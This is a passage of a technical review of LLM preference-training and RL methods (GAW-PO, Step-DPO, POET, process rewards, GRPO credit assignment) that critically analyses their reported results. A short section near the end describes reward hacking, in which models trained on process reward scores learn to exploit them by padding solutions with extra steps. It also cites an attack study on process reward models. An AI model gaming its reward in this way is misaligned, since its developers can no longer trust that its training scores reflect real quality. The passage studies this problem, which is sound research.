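GAW-PO came first on eight of the 11 tests. TIS-DPO came first on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and IPO came first on Omega 500, another mathematics test. On GPQA, GAW-PO scored below every other method and the untrained checkpoint. BBH and LiveCodeBench account for most of its lead over DPO. On the other nine tests, its average gain over DPO is only about 0.3 points.

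Each score is an average over three runs with different seeds. GAW-PO's leads over DPO on BBH, LiveCodeBench and MATH are several times larger than the standard deviations, as is its loss on GPQA. Some of its other leads are well within the noise, such as on AGI Eval, where GAW-PO scored 61.15 ± 0.74 and DPO 60.31 ± 1.08. The untrained checkpoint's scores also vary between runs, so at least part of the variation comes from testing. The researchers don't say whether they repeated the training for each seed. If they didn't, the true uncertainty is larger.

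A bigger problem is that GAW-PO was trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while most of the other methods used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, following the OLMo 3 recipe. That fivefold difference could easily produce a gain of one point. In a separate experiment that used the same learning rate for both, DPO and GAW-PO behaved similarly when $\beta$ was large, including at 0.1, the value used for the table. GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points over DPO is therefore weak evidence that the token weights help.

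The comparison is also weak evidence against AAO. The researchers tested a simplified version, with thresholds fixed at 0.6 and 0.3 instead of learned. AAO beat both DPO and TIS-DPO in its developers' experiments but lost to both here, on different tests and data. When a team tunes its own method and runs rivals from published settings, the results can show that the new method works in that team's setup, but they are much less reliable for ranking the methods.

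### Lowering beta

The experiment with equal learning rates gives stronger evidence. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls to 1% when the margin reaches about 46. At $\beta = 0.002$, this takes a margin of about 2,300, so training keeps pushing the rejected answer down for far longer.

DPO did best at a $\beta$ of around 0.02 and deteriorated quickly as $\beta$ fell further, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached its best average, 47.82%, at 0.002. That was higher than DPO's average at any value in the sweep and nearly six points higher than GAW-PO's score in the main comparison.

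This shows that GAW-PO tolerates much more aggressive training than DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. It is unclear whether DPO would also collapse at its usual, lower learning rate. The researchers also chose the best $\beta$ for each method on the same tests they used for the reported scores, which slightly inflates the scores of both.

### Does the upward push explain the gains?

At $\beta = 0.002$, the researchers compared GAW-PO with two simpler ways of weakening the penalty. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

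| Test | GAW-PO (%) | Equal weights (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MATH | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Equal weights prevented the collapse even though they contain no information about which tokens matter. Most of GAW-PO's advantage over DPO in this setting therefore comes from changing the balance between the two answers, including the upward push on shared openings.

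Gradient alignment added another 2.09 points. HumanEval+ alone accounts for more than half of that difference, and the three programming tests together account for about four fifths. On the four mathematics tests, equal weights did about as well. A faulty program can share a lot of correct code with a working one, which may partly explain this pattern, but a faulty calculation should also share many correct steps with a correct one.

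The HumanEval+ result also looks fragile. In one variant, the researchers replaced the global direction with separate averages for groups of similar preferred answers. With four or eight groups, the overall average score barely changed, but with two groups, HumanEval+ fell to 63.01%, close to the equal-weights score. The two-group version still used gradient alignment, so a small change in the reference directions removed nearly all of the gain on this test.

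Random weights are a harsher control than they seem because they vary more from token to token than GAW-PO's weights do. More than half of them fall outside GAW-PO's range of 0.27 to 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights within each answer would have kept the range the same.

A separate experiment on the same starting checkpoint supports the idea that an upward push is enough for stability. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) added a fine-tuning term that applies to every token of the preferred answers. One of the paper's losses compares the average log-ratio of eight preferred answers with that of eight rejected ones. Without the added term, the model's average over 15 tests fell from 42.2% early in training to 2.1% at the end. With the term, it was 47.8% at the end. In ordinary DPO with one pair per prompt, the term raised the final average from 45.6% to 48.3%, and HumanEval+ from 68.6%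 to 74.5%. These losses divide by answer length, unlike the DPO loss in the GAW-PO experiments. But the gain on HumanEval+ suggests that a plain fine-tuning term might provide much of the improvement on code that GAW-PO gets from its weights. The GAW-PO comparison doesn't include DPO with such a term.

Weakening the penalty doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues halved it in DPO-Shift, using a factor of 0.5, Llama-3-8B scored 6.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen2-7B scored 6.15, compared with 6.88. Strengthening the penalty by only 5% made the Llama model produce unreadable text. Halving the penalty seems to help most when DPO is close to collapse, and it can reduce quality when DPO is already stable.

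GAW-PO also has not been tested on near-copies. Its training pairs came from the OLMo 3 project, which tried to maximise the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Near-copies would make the upward push more important. In the pens pair, average weights would give the ten prefix tokens a combined coefficient of about +0.26, five times that of the 14 at the first difference. A useful test would train on near-copies using GAW-PO, equal weights, and an added fine-tuning term, and compare the results at the same learning rate.

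## What changes when single reasoning steps are compared or scored?

A step-level comparison trains the model on two candidates for the next step of a solution, instead of two complete solutions. Lai, Tian and colleagues introduced the best-known version, *Step-DPO* (2024), because plain DPO had done little to improve long mathematical solutions. They argue that most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting a whole solution also discards its correct early steps. This can explain DPO's weak results only when the two answers word their early steps differently, because an identical opening cancels out in DPO.

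### How Step-DPO builds a pair

The model first solves problems with known answers, numbering its steps, and the developers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 or a person then checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one. The model receives the problem and the correct steps before the error, and samples new continuations, one of which supplies a correct next step. The dataset contains about 10,000 pairs, each matching a correct step with the wrong one it replaces.

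Let $c$ be the correct steps before the error, $s_w$ the correct next step and $s_l$ the wrong one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, c)}\right)$$

In the pens example, $c$ is "3 × 4 = 12," and the two steps are "12 + 2 = 14." and "12 + 2 = 16." Training does not use the sentence that states the final answer.

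### Step-DPO is DPO on shortened answers

Take the two complete answers and cut both off at the end of the step that contains the error. Both shortened answers begin with $c$, and DPO treats a shared prefix as if it were part of the prompt. Moving $c$ into the prompt gives exactly the Step-DPO loss, so the two losses have the same gradient throughout training. (The shortened answers must not end with a termination token, which would add a term of its own.)

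Any advantage over DPO must therefore come from how Step-DPO changes the pair. One change is that it removes the text after the compared step, which in the pens pair is the last five tokens of each answer. This makes little difference there because almost all of the learning happens at the faulty sum. It matters more when the later text is long and uncertain. In the earlier example with 45 suffix tokens, cutting both answers right after the differing number would leave the preferred answer with a gain of 0.9 instead of zero. Without later text, the margin also has to come from the step. Under whole-answer DPO, the model can build the margin by making 16 less likely at position 16, and the updates then shrink before it has learned much about the sum.

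Step-DPO also pairs the two steps at the point of error. Suppose the preferred pens solution began "Three boxes hold 12 pens" and the rejected one still began "3 × 4 = 12". The answers would then differ from the first token, so the correct multiplication in the rejected answer would get its coefficient of −0.05 with no matching +0.05 in the same context. In this case DPO does penalise a correct step, as Lai and colleagues say. Step-DPO avoids this by sampling the preferred step as a continuation of the rejected solution's opening, so both answers share an identical prefix and its coefficients cancel.

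The correct step also comes from the model being trained. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2-7B scored 54.8% on MATH before preference training, 55.1% after training with GPT-4's corrections, and 55.8% after training with its own correct steps. Their comparison with DPO used 5,000 training pairs.

| Model | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
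| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The 7B model's advantage over DPO is well within that range, and the 72B model's is only slightly outside it. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Running DPO on the Step-DPO pairs, with each step continued to a full solution, would show how much the later text matters.

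*Step-Controlled DPO* comes close to this arrangement. It generates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step and trains on them with ordinary DPO, so the text after the error stays in the loss.

### Weighting every step

Step-DPO ignores everything after the first error, including steps that might be informative. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, keep the complete solutions and weight each step's gradient by a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 from a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution. The weights are

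$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ (preferred)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ (rejected)}$$

The method gives more weight to high-scoring steps in the preferred answer and to low-scoring steps in the rejected one. In the main setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, no step can weigh more than 1.65 times as much as another in the same answer, so the correction is mild.

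Suppose the three steps of the correct pens solution each score 0.9, and those of the wrong one score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The shared multiplication step has a weight of 0.33 in the preferred answer and 0.25 in the rejected one. Because these weights differ, the step no longer cancels, and training slightly raises its probability.

When $\gamma$ is zero, each step's weight is one divided by the number of steps in its answer. Xu and colleagues say that the method then becomes plain DPO, but this is true only up to scale, and only if both answers have the same number of steps. If the rejected solution has ten steps and the preferred one has five, each rejected step has half the weight of a preferred one. Some of the method's stability may come from this change in balance, which resembles SimPO's division by length.

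| Model | Test | Before (%) | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) | Full-Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
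| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

In the Full-Step-DPO experiment, DPO lowered Qwen2-7B's MATH score by 33.9 points, but in the Step-DPO experiment it raised the same fine-tuned model's score by 0.2. The drop therefore reflects the training pairs or settings at least as much as the whole-answer loss, so Full-Step-DPO's large lead over DPO is weak evidence for the value of step-level training. Its lead over Step-DPO, which ranges from 0.3 to 3.2 points across all eight rows, is more informative. But the two methods also used different data, with Step-DPO using its published pairs and Full-Step-DPO forming 16 pairs per problem from 32 new solutions.

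Xu and colleagues provide better evidence for the weights by varying $\gamma$ on MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\gamma$ and fell when the weights were nearly equal or concentrated on one step.

### Step labels without an identical opening

In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) applied step labels to ordinary pairs, where the correct steps of the two solutions need not match. They took solutions with a value for each step from a search tree, and paired each correct solution with a wrong one to the same problem. Steps in the wrong solution counted as correct if their value was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their version of Step-DPO includes these steps when computing the loss but blocks their gradient, so training doesn't lower their probability.

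Relative to the reference model, the correct solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the blocked gradients. The researchers conclude that penalising correct steps in wrong answers had made the correct answers less likely, which fits the case of differently worded steps. But their loss also removes part of the gradient that would offset the increase in the preferred answer's likelihood. They describe the loss as equivalent to Step-DPO when the two solutions branch from the same opening, but in that case only the value of the loss is the same, not the gradient. In the pens example with $\beta = 0.1$, each token of "3 × 4 = 12" would start with a coefficient of +0.05 instead of zero. Some of the rise in likelihood could therefore come from an effect like that of a fine-tuning term.

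The higher likelihoods hardly affected accuracy. The DeepSeek model went from 68.4% to 68.5% on GSM8K and from 46.9% to 47.0% on MATH. The Qwen model fell from 67.2% to 66.1% on GSM8K and rose from 47.8% to 48.4% on MATH.

Wang and colleagues also tried the loss from Step-KTO, which extends KTO by passing each step's log-ratio through its own sigmoid, with a label for that step. They found that it didn't improve performance. Their results labeled "Step-KTO" instead come from ordinary KTO with gradients blocked on the correct steps of wrong solutions. On paired data, this variant matched ordinary KTO in two of four comparisons and did worse in the other two. The complete Step-KTO method also generates new training data, so these experiments are evidence against its loss but not necessarily against the whole method.

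Step labels helped PIPA's own two losses more. These losses train an extra output to predict whether each step is correct. Adding step labels raised the MATH score in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, but lowered the GSM8K score in five of eight. Step labels may add little on GSM8K because its solutions are short and easy.

### Letting the model compare its own steps

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed the outside checker from the training rounds. At each step of a solution, the model samples six candidates and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins become a training pair, and the solution continues from the one with the most wins. Both candidates follow the same context, so the loss has the same form as Step-DPO's. The updated model then repeats the process.

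The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models to write numbered steps and to judge them, then ran three rounds of this training. The baseline trained on whole answers that the model had scored. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Method | After fine-tuning (%) | After three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B | Single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
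| 72B | Whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B | Single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have a large effect on these averages. They account for about four fifths of the 72B model's step-level gain, with three more correct answers on AIME and five more on AMC. On MATH, the same model went from 75.6% to 76.6%. The 7B model's MATH score improved more clearly, from 69.5% to 73.3%, compared with 69.0% to 70.2% for the baseline.

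Label quality could explain much of this difference. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, its agreement with people was 0.88 for comparisons between steps but only 0.32 for scores of whole solutions. Step-level training may have worked better here mainly because the model could identify the better step.

On MATH, the 72B model's solutions also went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58% longer, so the total length hardly changed. The model was putting more into each step, and a judge that compares steps can favour this even if it adds nothing to the solution.

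### Cutting both answers to the same length

Truncation can also help when nobody has marked the steps. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents POET, which cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then trains as usual. They argue that early tokens largely determine an answer's quality but make up a small part of its total log-probability.

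Training on shortened answers provably leads to the same best policy if each answer's score includes the value of the state at the cut, meaning the reward still expected from there. POET leaves this value out, which works if the value is similar for both answers or if the better answer is already ahead. In a check with a reward model, cutting preserved the ranking in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data.

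| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, with POET (%) | Arena-Hard, DPO (%) | Arena-Hard, with POET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected. The gains are large for the two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, but POET's emphasis on early tokens explains little of the gain for Mistral-7B. Keeping only the first quarter of each answer, without making the lengths equal, gave 14.1%. SamPO, which equalises the token counts by random sampling and doesn't favour early tokens, reached 22.4%, achieving about four fifths of POET's gain over DPO, so equal length seems to matter most. With SimPO, which already averages over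 length, POET still raised Mistral-7B from 20.0% to 24.2%, while SamPO gave no improvement. Equal lengths also make the shared prefix cancel in SimPO, though this can explain little when the answers overlap little.

On harmful requests, POET increased the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. According to Xiao and colleagues, this happened because a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words.

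POET can make results worse when the difference that decides the ranking comes late in the answers. In the dataset where cutting preserved 93.8% of rankings, POET lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval score by 2.8 points. In two others, where cutting preserved 98.5% and 98.9%, it raised the score by 2.0 and 2.9 points. The risk is especially high when the two answers are nearly identical. If the rejected pens solution were correct but added a false sentence at the end, POET would remove that sentence, and the two answers would be identical except possibly for the termination token.

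### Step values from sampled completions

Comparing steps shows only which one is better. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, whereas an outcome reward checks only the final answer. Developers can train a process reward model to predict the step-level feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which released the PRM800K dataset, showed that step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. The early datasets relied on human labels, which are expensive and require people who can follow the mathematics.

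Sampling offers a cheaper estimate. A program stops a solution after a given step, has a model complete it $N$ times, and counts how many completions reach the right answer. The credit of a step $s$ after the partial solution $c$ is the change in that success rate:

$$\hat V(c) = \frac{\text{successful completions from } c}{N}, \qquad \text{credit}(s) = \hat V(c, s) - \hat V(c)$$

Suppose the model completes the wrong pens solution eight times from just before the faulty sum and eight times from just after it. Six of the first eight completions reach the correct answer, but only one of the second eight does, by correcting the mistake.

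| Point in the solution | Successful completions | Value | Credit of the step just written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | – |
| After "3 × 4 = 12," | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After "12 + 2 = 16." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| After "The answer is 16." | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 |

The faulty sum gets a credit of 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625, and the correct multiplication gets zero. The value after the multiplication depends only on the text so far, so it is the same in the correct and incorrect solutions. The credits add up to the final result minus the starting value, so a harmless extra step gets zero credit.

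Eight completions give a rough estimate. The 95% interval around −0.625 is about ±0.38, which is narrow enough to distinguish the faulty sum from noise, but a credit of −0.125 elsewhere could easily be noise. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 460 completions at each point.

The credit above is the step's advantage $A$ under the sampling model. *GPO* (2025) shows that if advantages determine the preferences, step-level DPO has the same best policy as supervised training that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the faulty sum would get a weight of 0.29, and a step with a credit of +0.125 would get 1.28. Training on preference pairs built at the steps that most influence the outcome beat ordinary DPO on all seven scores in the paper, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

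Values estimated from sampled completions can also replace GPT-4's checks in Step-DPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels each step in its Step-DPO baseline this way, using at least eight completions. Search trees can provide the pairs directly. MCTS-DPO, described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), chooses steps with high and low estimated values from the tree.

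Xu and colleagues used even less computation to label steps for Full-Step-DPO. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and gave every step of a solution the label of its final answer. For a single solution, this is the same crude credit assignment as in whole-answer training, but the errors can average out across solutions. If eight solutions begin with "3 × 4 = 12" and six of them succeed, the step gets six labels of 1 and two of 0, and the score that minimises the model's loss is 0.75, the same value as in the table. Collecting these labels took 8.5 GPU-hours, and sampling extra completions for each step changed accuracy by about one point. The averaging depends on similar steps recurring across solutions, so it should work best for shared openings and worst for unusual steps.

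### Do process rewards still beat outcome rewards?

Methods that score single steps have no general advantage in recent work, partly because their labels are unreliable. Labels based on sampled completions can be wrong because a completion can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. In the example above, a rule that accepted any step with at least one successful completion would label the faulty sum as correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that these labels can still be worse than those from people or from language models acting as judges, although keeping only labels on which different methods agree can help.

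Outcome labels may be enough to train a good step checker. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction, but checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so training also improves the step labels. Trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a four-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. It beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, though not the older o1-mini. This result shows that a model can learn to find errors without step labels, but not whether its scores make good training rewards.

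Even a useful scorer may add little when the model generating the solutions is strong. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 15 solutions per GSM8K problem and used their process reward model to choose one. For the two weaker models they tested, this often beat a majority vote over the final answers, which needs no reward model. But the majority vote did better for DeepSeekMath-7B and Qwen2-7B.

A model trained on step scores can also learn to exploit them by adding steps. Suppose a process reward model gives each plausible step 0.9 and training adds up the scores. A three-step solution gets 2.7 and a ten-step solution gets 9, even if the longer one ends in a wrong answer. Rewarding the change in value, as in the table above, removes this incentive as long as the values are accurate. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, warns that process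 feedback can make training less stable and produce overlong reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found weaknesses in process reward models by altering solutions and by searching directly for text that scores well. To test whether ordinary training also leads to gaming, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward, and tracked both the scores and the true accuracy. If the scores rise but accuracy doesn't, the model has learned to exploit the reward model.

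For this reason, some recent methods keep the outcome check and use step scores only within the limits it sets. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the central problem as adding process rewards to GRPO without losing the reliability of a verified final answer. Posterior GRPO, a code-generation method covered in the survey, adds a reward for good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. This prevents faulty programs from being rewarded for reasoning that looks good, but it also means that correct early steps in a faulty program earn nothing.

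## How is credit divided among overlapping solutions in reinforcement learning?

In GRPO, the net update on a shared opening depends on how often rollouts with that opening succeed compared with the whole group. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update from a wrong rollout penalizes its correct early steps as well as its mistake. But other rollouts often contain the same steps after the same context, and GRPO sums the updates from all of them.

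### The net update on a shared prefix

Suppose $n$ rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens. The contexts are identical, so each of these tokens has the same gradient in all $n$ rollouts and only the advantages differ. If every token has equal weight in the loss and the model hasn't changed since it wrote the rollouts, the net coefficient on each prefix token is proportional to

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = n\,\frac{\bar r_S - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

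where $S$ is the set of rollouts with this prefix, $\bar r_S$ is their mean reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group.

For example, suppose a model attempts the pens problem eight times and gets it right four times. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. All eight begin with "Start with the boxes." Four then continue with "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 =", and three of those four finish correctly.

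| Tokens | Rollouts with these tokens | Correct | Net coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the boxes. | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = | 4 | 3 | +2 |
| 14, after that prefix | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| 16, after that prefix | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The wrong rollout lowers the coefficient on its correct multiplication by 1, but the three correct rollouts raise it by 3, for a net of +2. If only one of the four rollouts had been correct, the net coefficient would be −2.

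In GRPO, an opening common to the whole group gets no net update because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows. In a group of one correct and one wrong rollout, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the updates to the rollouts' common opening cancel exactly as they do for a preference pair in DPO.

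The opposing signals therefore average into an estimate of how good the prefix is. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that ordinary GRPO has the same objective as a method that rewards each token with the mean final reward of all rollouts that share the text up to and including that token. A process reward model is trained to predict this kind of step value, but GRPO gets it from rollouts it already samples. The proof assumes that all tokens in the group have equal weight and that the model is updated only once per batch.

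How much this helps depends on how far the rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with six rollouts per group. In all but 12 of 6,700 groups, some of the rollouts shared an opening that the others did not. That count includes groups where two rollouts shared only one extra token, so it is weak evidence of how much text received a useful estimate. The shared portion grew during training as accuracy levelled off. Once a rollout has separated from all the others, its remaining tokens all have the same advantage, even if there are thousands of them.

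The implicit rewards also differ slightly from the step credit in the previous section. In the table, the tokens "12 + 2 =" get +2, but their step credit would be zero because they don't improve on the success rate that the multiplication had already reached. On average this does little harm. Mishra and colleagues show that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. If a token doesn't influence the outcome, the updates to it and to its alternatives should roughly balance over many groups. The uniform advantage is therefore a noisy form of credit, and the noise is worst for long rollouts that share little text.

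### Should frequent prefixes count for more?

Sullivan and Koller object to the factor $n$. In their example, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. Rollouts with the shared opening have a mean reward of 0.33, against 0.42 for the whole group, so each opening token gets an average advantage of −0.22 per rollout, or −0.66 in total. GRPO therefore makes the opening of the best rollout less likely. This is correct for the current model, because its solutions that start this way score below average. But the model will then sample the opening less often and have fewer chances to learn the continuation that earned 1.

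λ-GRPO divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. The opening then gets −0.22 instead of −0.66, and the multiplication in the pens example gets +0.5 instead of +2. The sign of each token's update stays the same.

The first test used GPT-2, which had to find the best path through a small tree where most paths with the same opening earned a negative reward. In one setting, the GRPO models found the best path early but never chose it in the last 50 steps, while the λ-GRPO models chose it 75% of the time. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

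| Model | KL penalty | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | λ-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | none | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The largest gain comes from a setting where GRPO had made the model worse, so it partly reflects a poor baseline. Results on individual tests are also inconsistent. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model scored 8.0 points higher with λ-GRPO than with GRPO when trained without the penalty, but 3.2 points lower when trained with it. λ-GRPO needs no extra rollouts and added about ten seconds or less to an entire training run.

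Dividing by the count also changes the balance between equally good tokens. Suppose a prefix is better than average and two next tokens lead to equally good results, but the model writes one of them far more often. GRPO leaves their probabilities unchanged on average, because the common token's smaller gradient appears in more rollouts. λ-GRPO gives both tokens the same coefficient, which raises the rarer token's probability. After a prefix that is worse than average, λ-GRPO makes the common token even more dominant.

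### Length averaging and clipping

Because the original GRPO loss averages within each rollout first, tokens in short rollouts count for more. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, give the resulting coefficient for a token that a correct rollout $j$ and a wrong rollout $k$ share:

$$\frac{A_j}{|y_j|} + \frac{A_k}{|y_k|}$$

Suppose the three correct rollouts with the multiplication in the pens group have 400 tokens each and the wrong one has 100. The net coefficient is 3/400 − 1/100 = −0.0025, so GRPO would lower the probability of an opening that succeeds three times out of four. If all four rollouts had 100 tokens, the coefficient would be +0.02. SimPO leaves the same kind of residue. Averaging over all the group's tokens together removes it, and according to Sullivan and Koller, common software such as TRL now does this.

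Clipping can also upset the balance between positive and negative advantages when training makes several updates on one batch. If a shared token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the gradient from rollouts with positive advantages but keeps it for those with negative ones, so the net update lowers the probability. The reverse happens below the lower limit. If the probabilities of tokens in an opening shared by the whole group drift too far, these updates therefore pull them back towards their values under the model that generated the rollouts.

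Xie and colleagues conclude from their formula that shared tokens pull the model in opposite directions and make training oscillate. That doesn't follow when the contexts are identical, because the opposing terms are added together before the model changes, which produces a smaller step. Their experiments also left out length averaging, so the imbalance in the formula can't explain the instability they observed. Similar tokens in different contexts are a more plausible cause, since their gradients don't cancel exactly.

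### Correct rollouts that hardly become more likely

Rollouts for the same prompt tend to have similar gradients. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K and compared the gradients from individual rollouts. Even in groups of eight rollouts, most of the update lay along about two directions.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether penalizing wrong rollouts holds down the likelihood of correct ones. They sampled eight rollouts per question and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong rollouts. For each question, they made one GRPO update from the original model and measured the average change in the correct rollouts' log-likelihood. They used MATH questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and AIME questions for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

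On many questions, the correct rollouts became only slightly more likely, and with the DeepSeek model they became less likely on a large share of questions. Deng and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for both a fall in likelihood and a negligible rise.

They then set all negative advantages to zero, so that the model learned only from correct rollouts. The likelihood gains became much larger, often several times as large on the questions that had gained least. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some questions gained less than under GRPO, so penalizing wrong rollouts can also make correct ones more likely.

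The positive-only version was also no better at solving problems. After full training with it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% with GRPO. This is probably because likelihood gains measure how strongly the model learns to repeat the correct solutions it sampled, while accuracy depends on all correct solutions. Lowering the likelihood of wrong solutions can make correct ones outside the sampled group more likely.

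The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong rollouts that were nearly right. One solution to a problem about a quadratic graph was correct until the last step, where it gave 20 instead of 21. In another case, the DeepSeek model reached the correct answer, 770, several times but kept checking its work until it ran out of space.

### NTHR

Deng and colleagues trace the effect to tokens in wrong rollouts that resemble tokens in correct ones. Their score, the negative token hidden reward or NTHR, resembles CHES but works on one token at a time. For a token $k'$ in a wrong rollout, it is

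$$s_{k'} = \sum_{k} \langle e_k - p_k,\ e_{k'} - p_{k'} \rangle\,\langle h_k, h_{k'} \rangle$$

where $k$ runs over every token of every correct rollout. The vector $h$ is the hidden state, $p$ holds the model's next-token probabilities, and $e$ has a one for the token actually written and zeros elsewhere. The difference $e - p$ is therefore the model's prediction error. A high score means that lowering token $k'$ would also lower the correct rollouts. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty score close to zero.

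To set a threshold, the method scores the tokens of the correct rollouts in the same way, averages the scores within each rollout and takes the lowest average. It then multiplies the advantage of any token in a wrong rollout that scores above this threshold by $2|0.5 - p|$, where $p$ is now the share of correct rollouts. These tokens get no penalty if half the rollouts are correct, and 75% of the original penalty if one in eight is correct.

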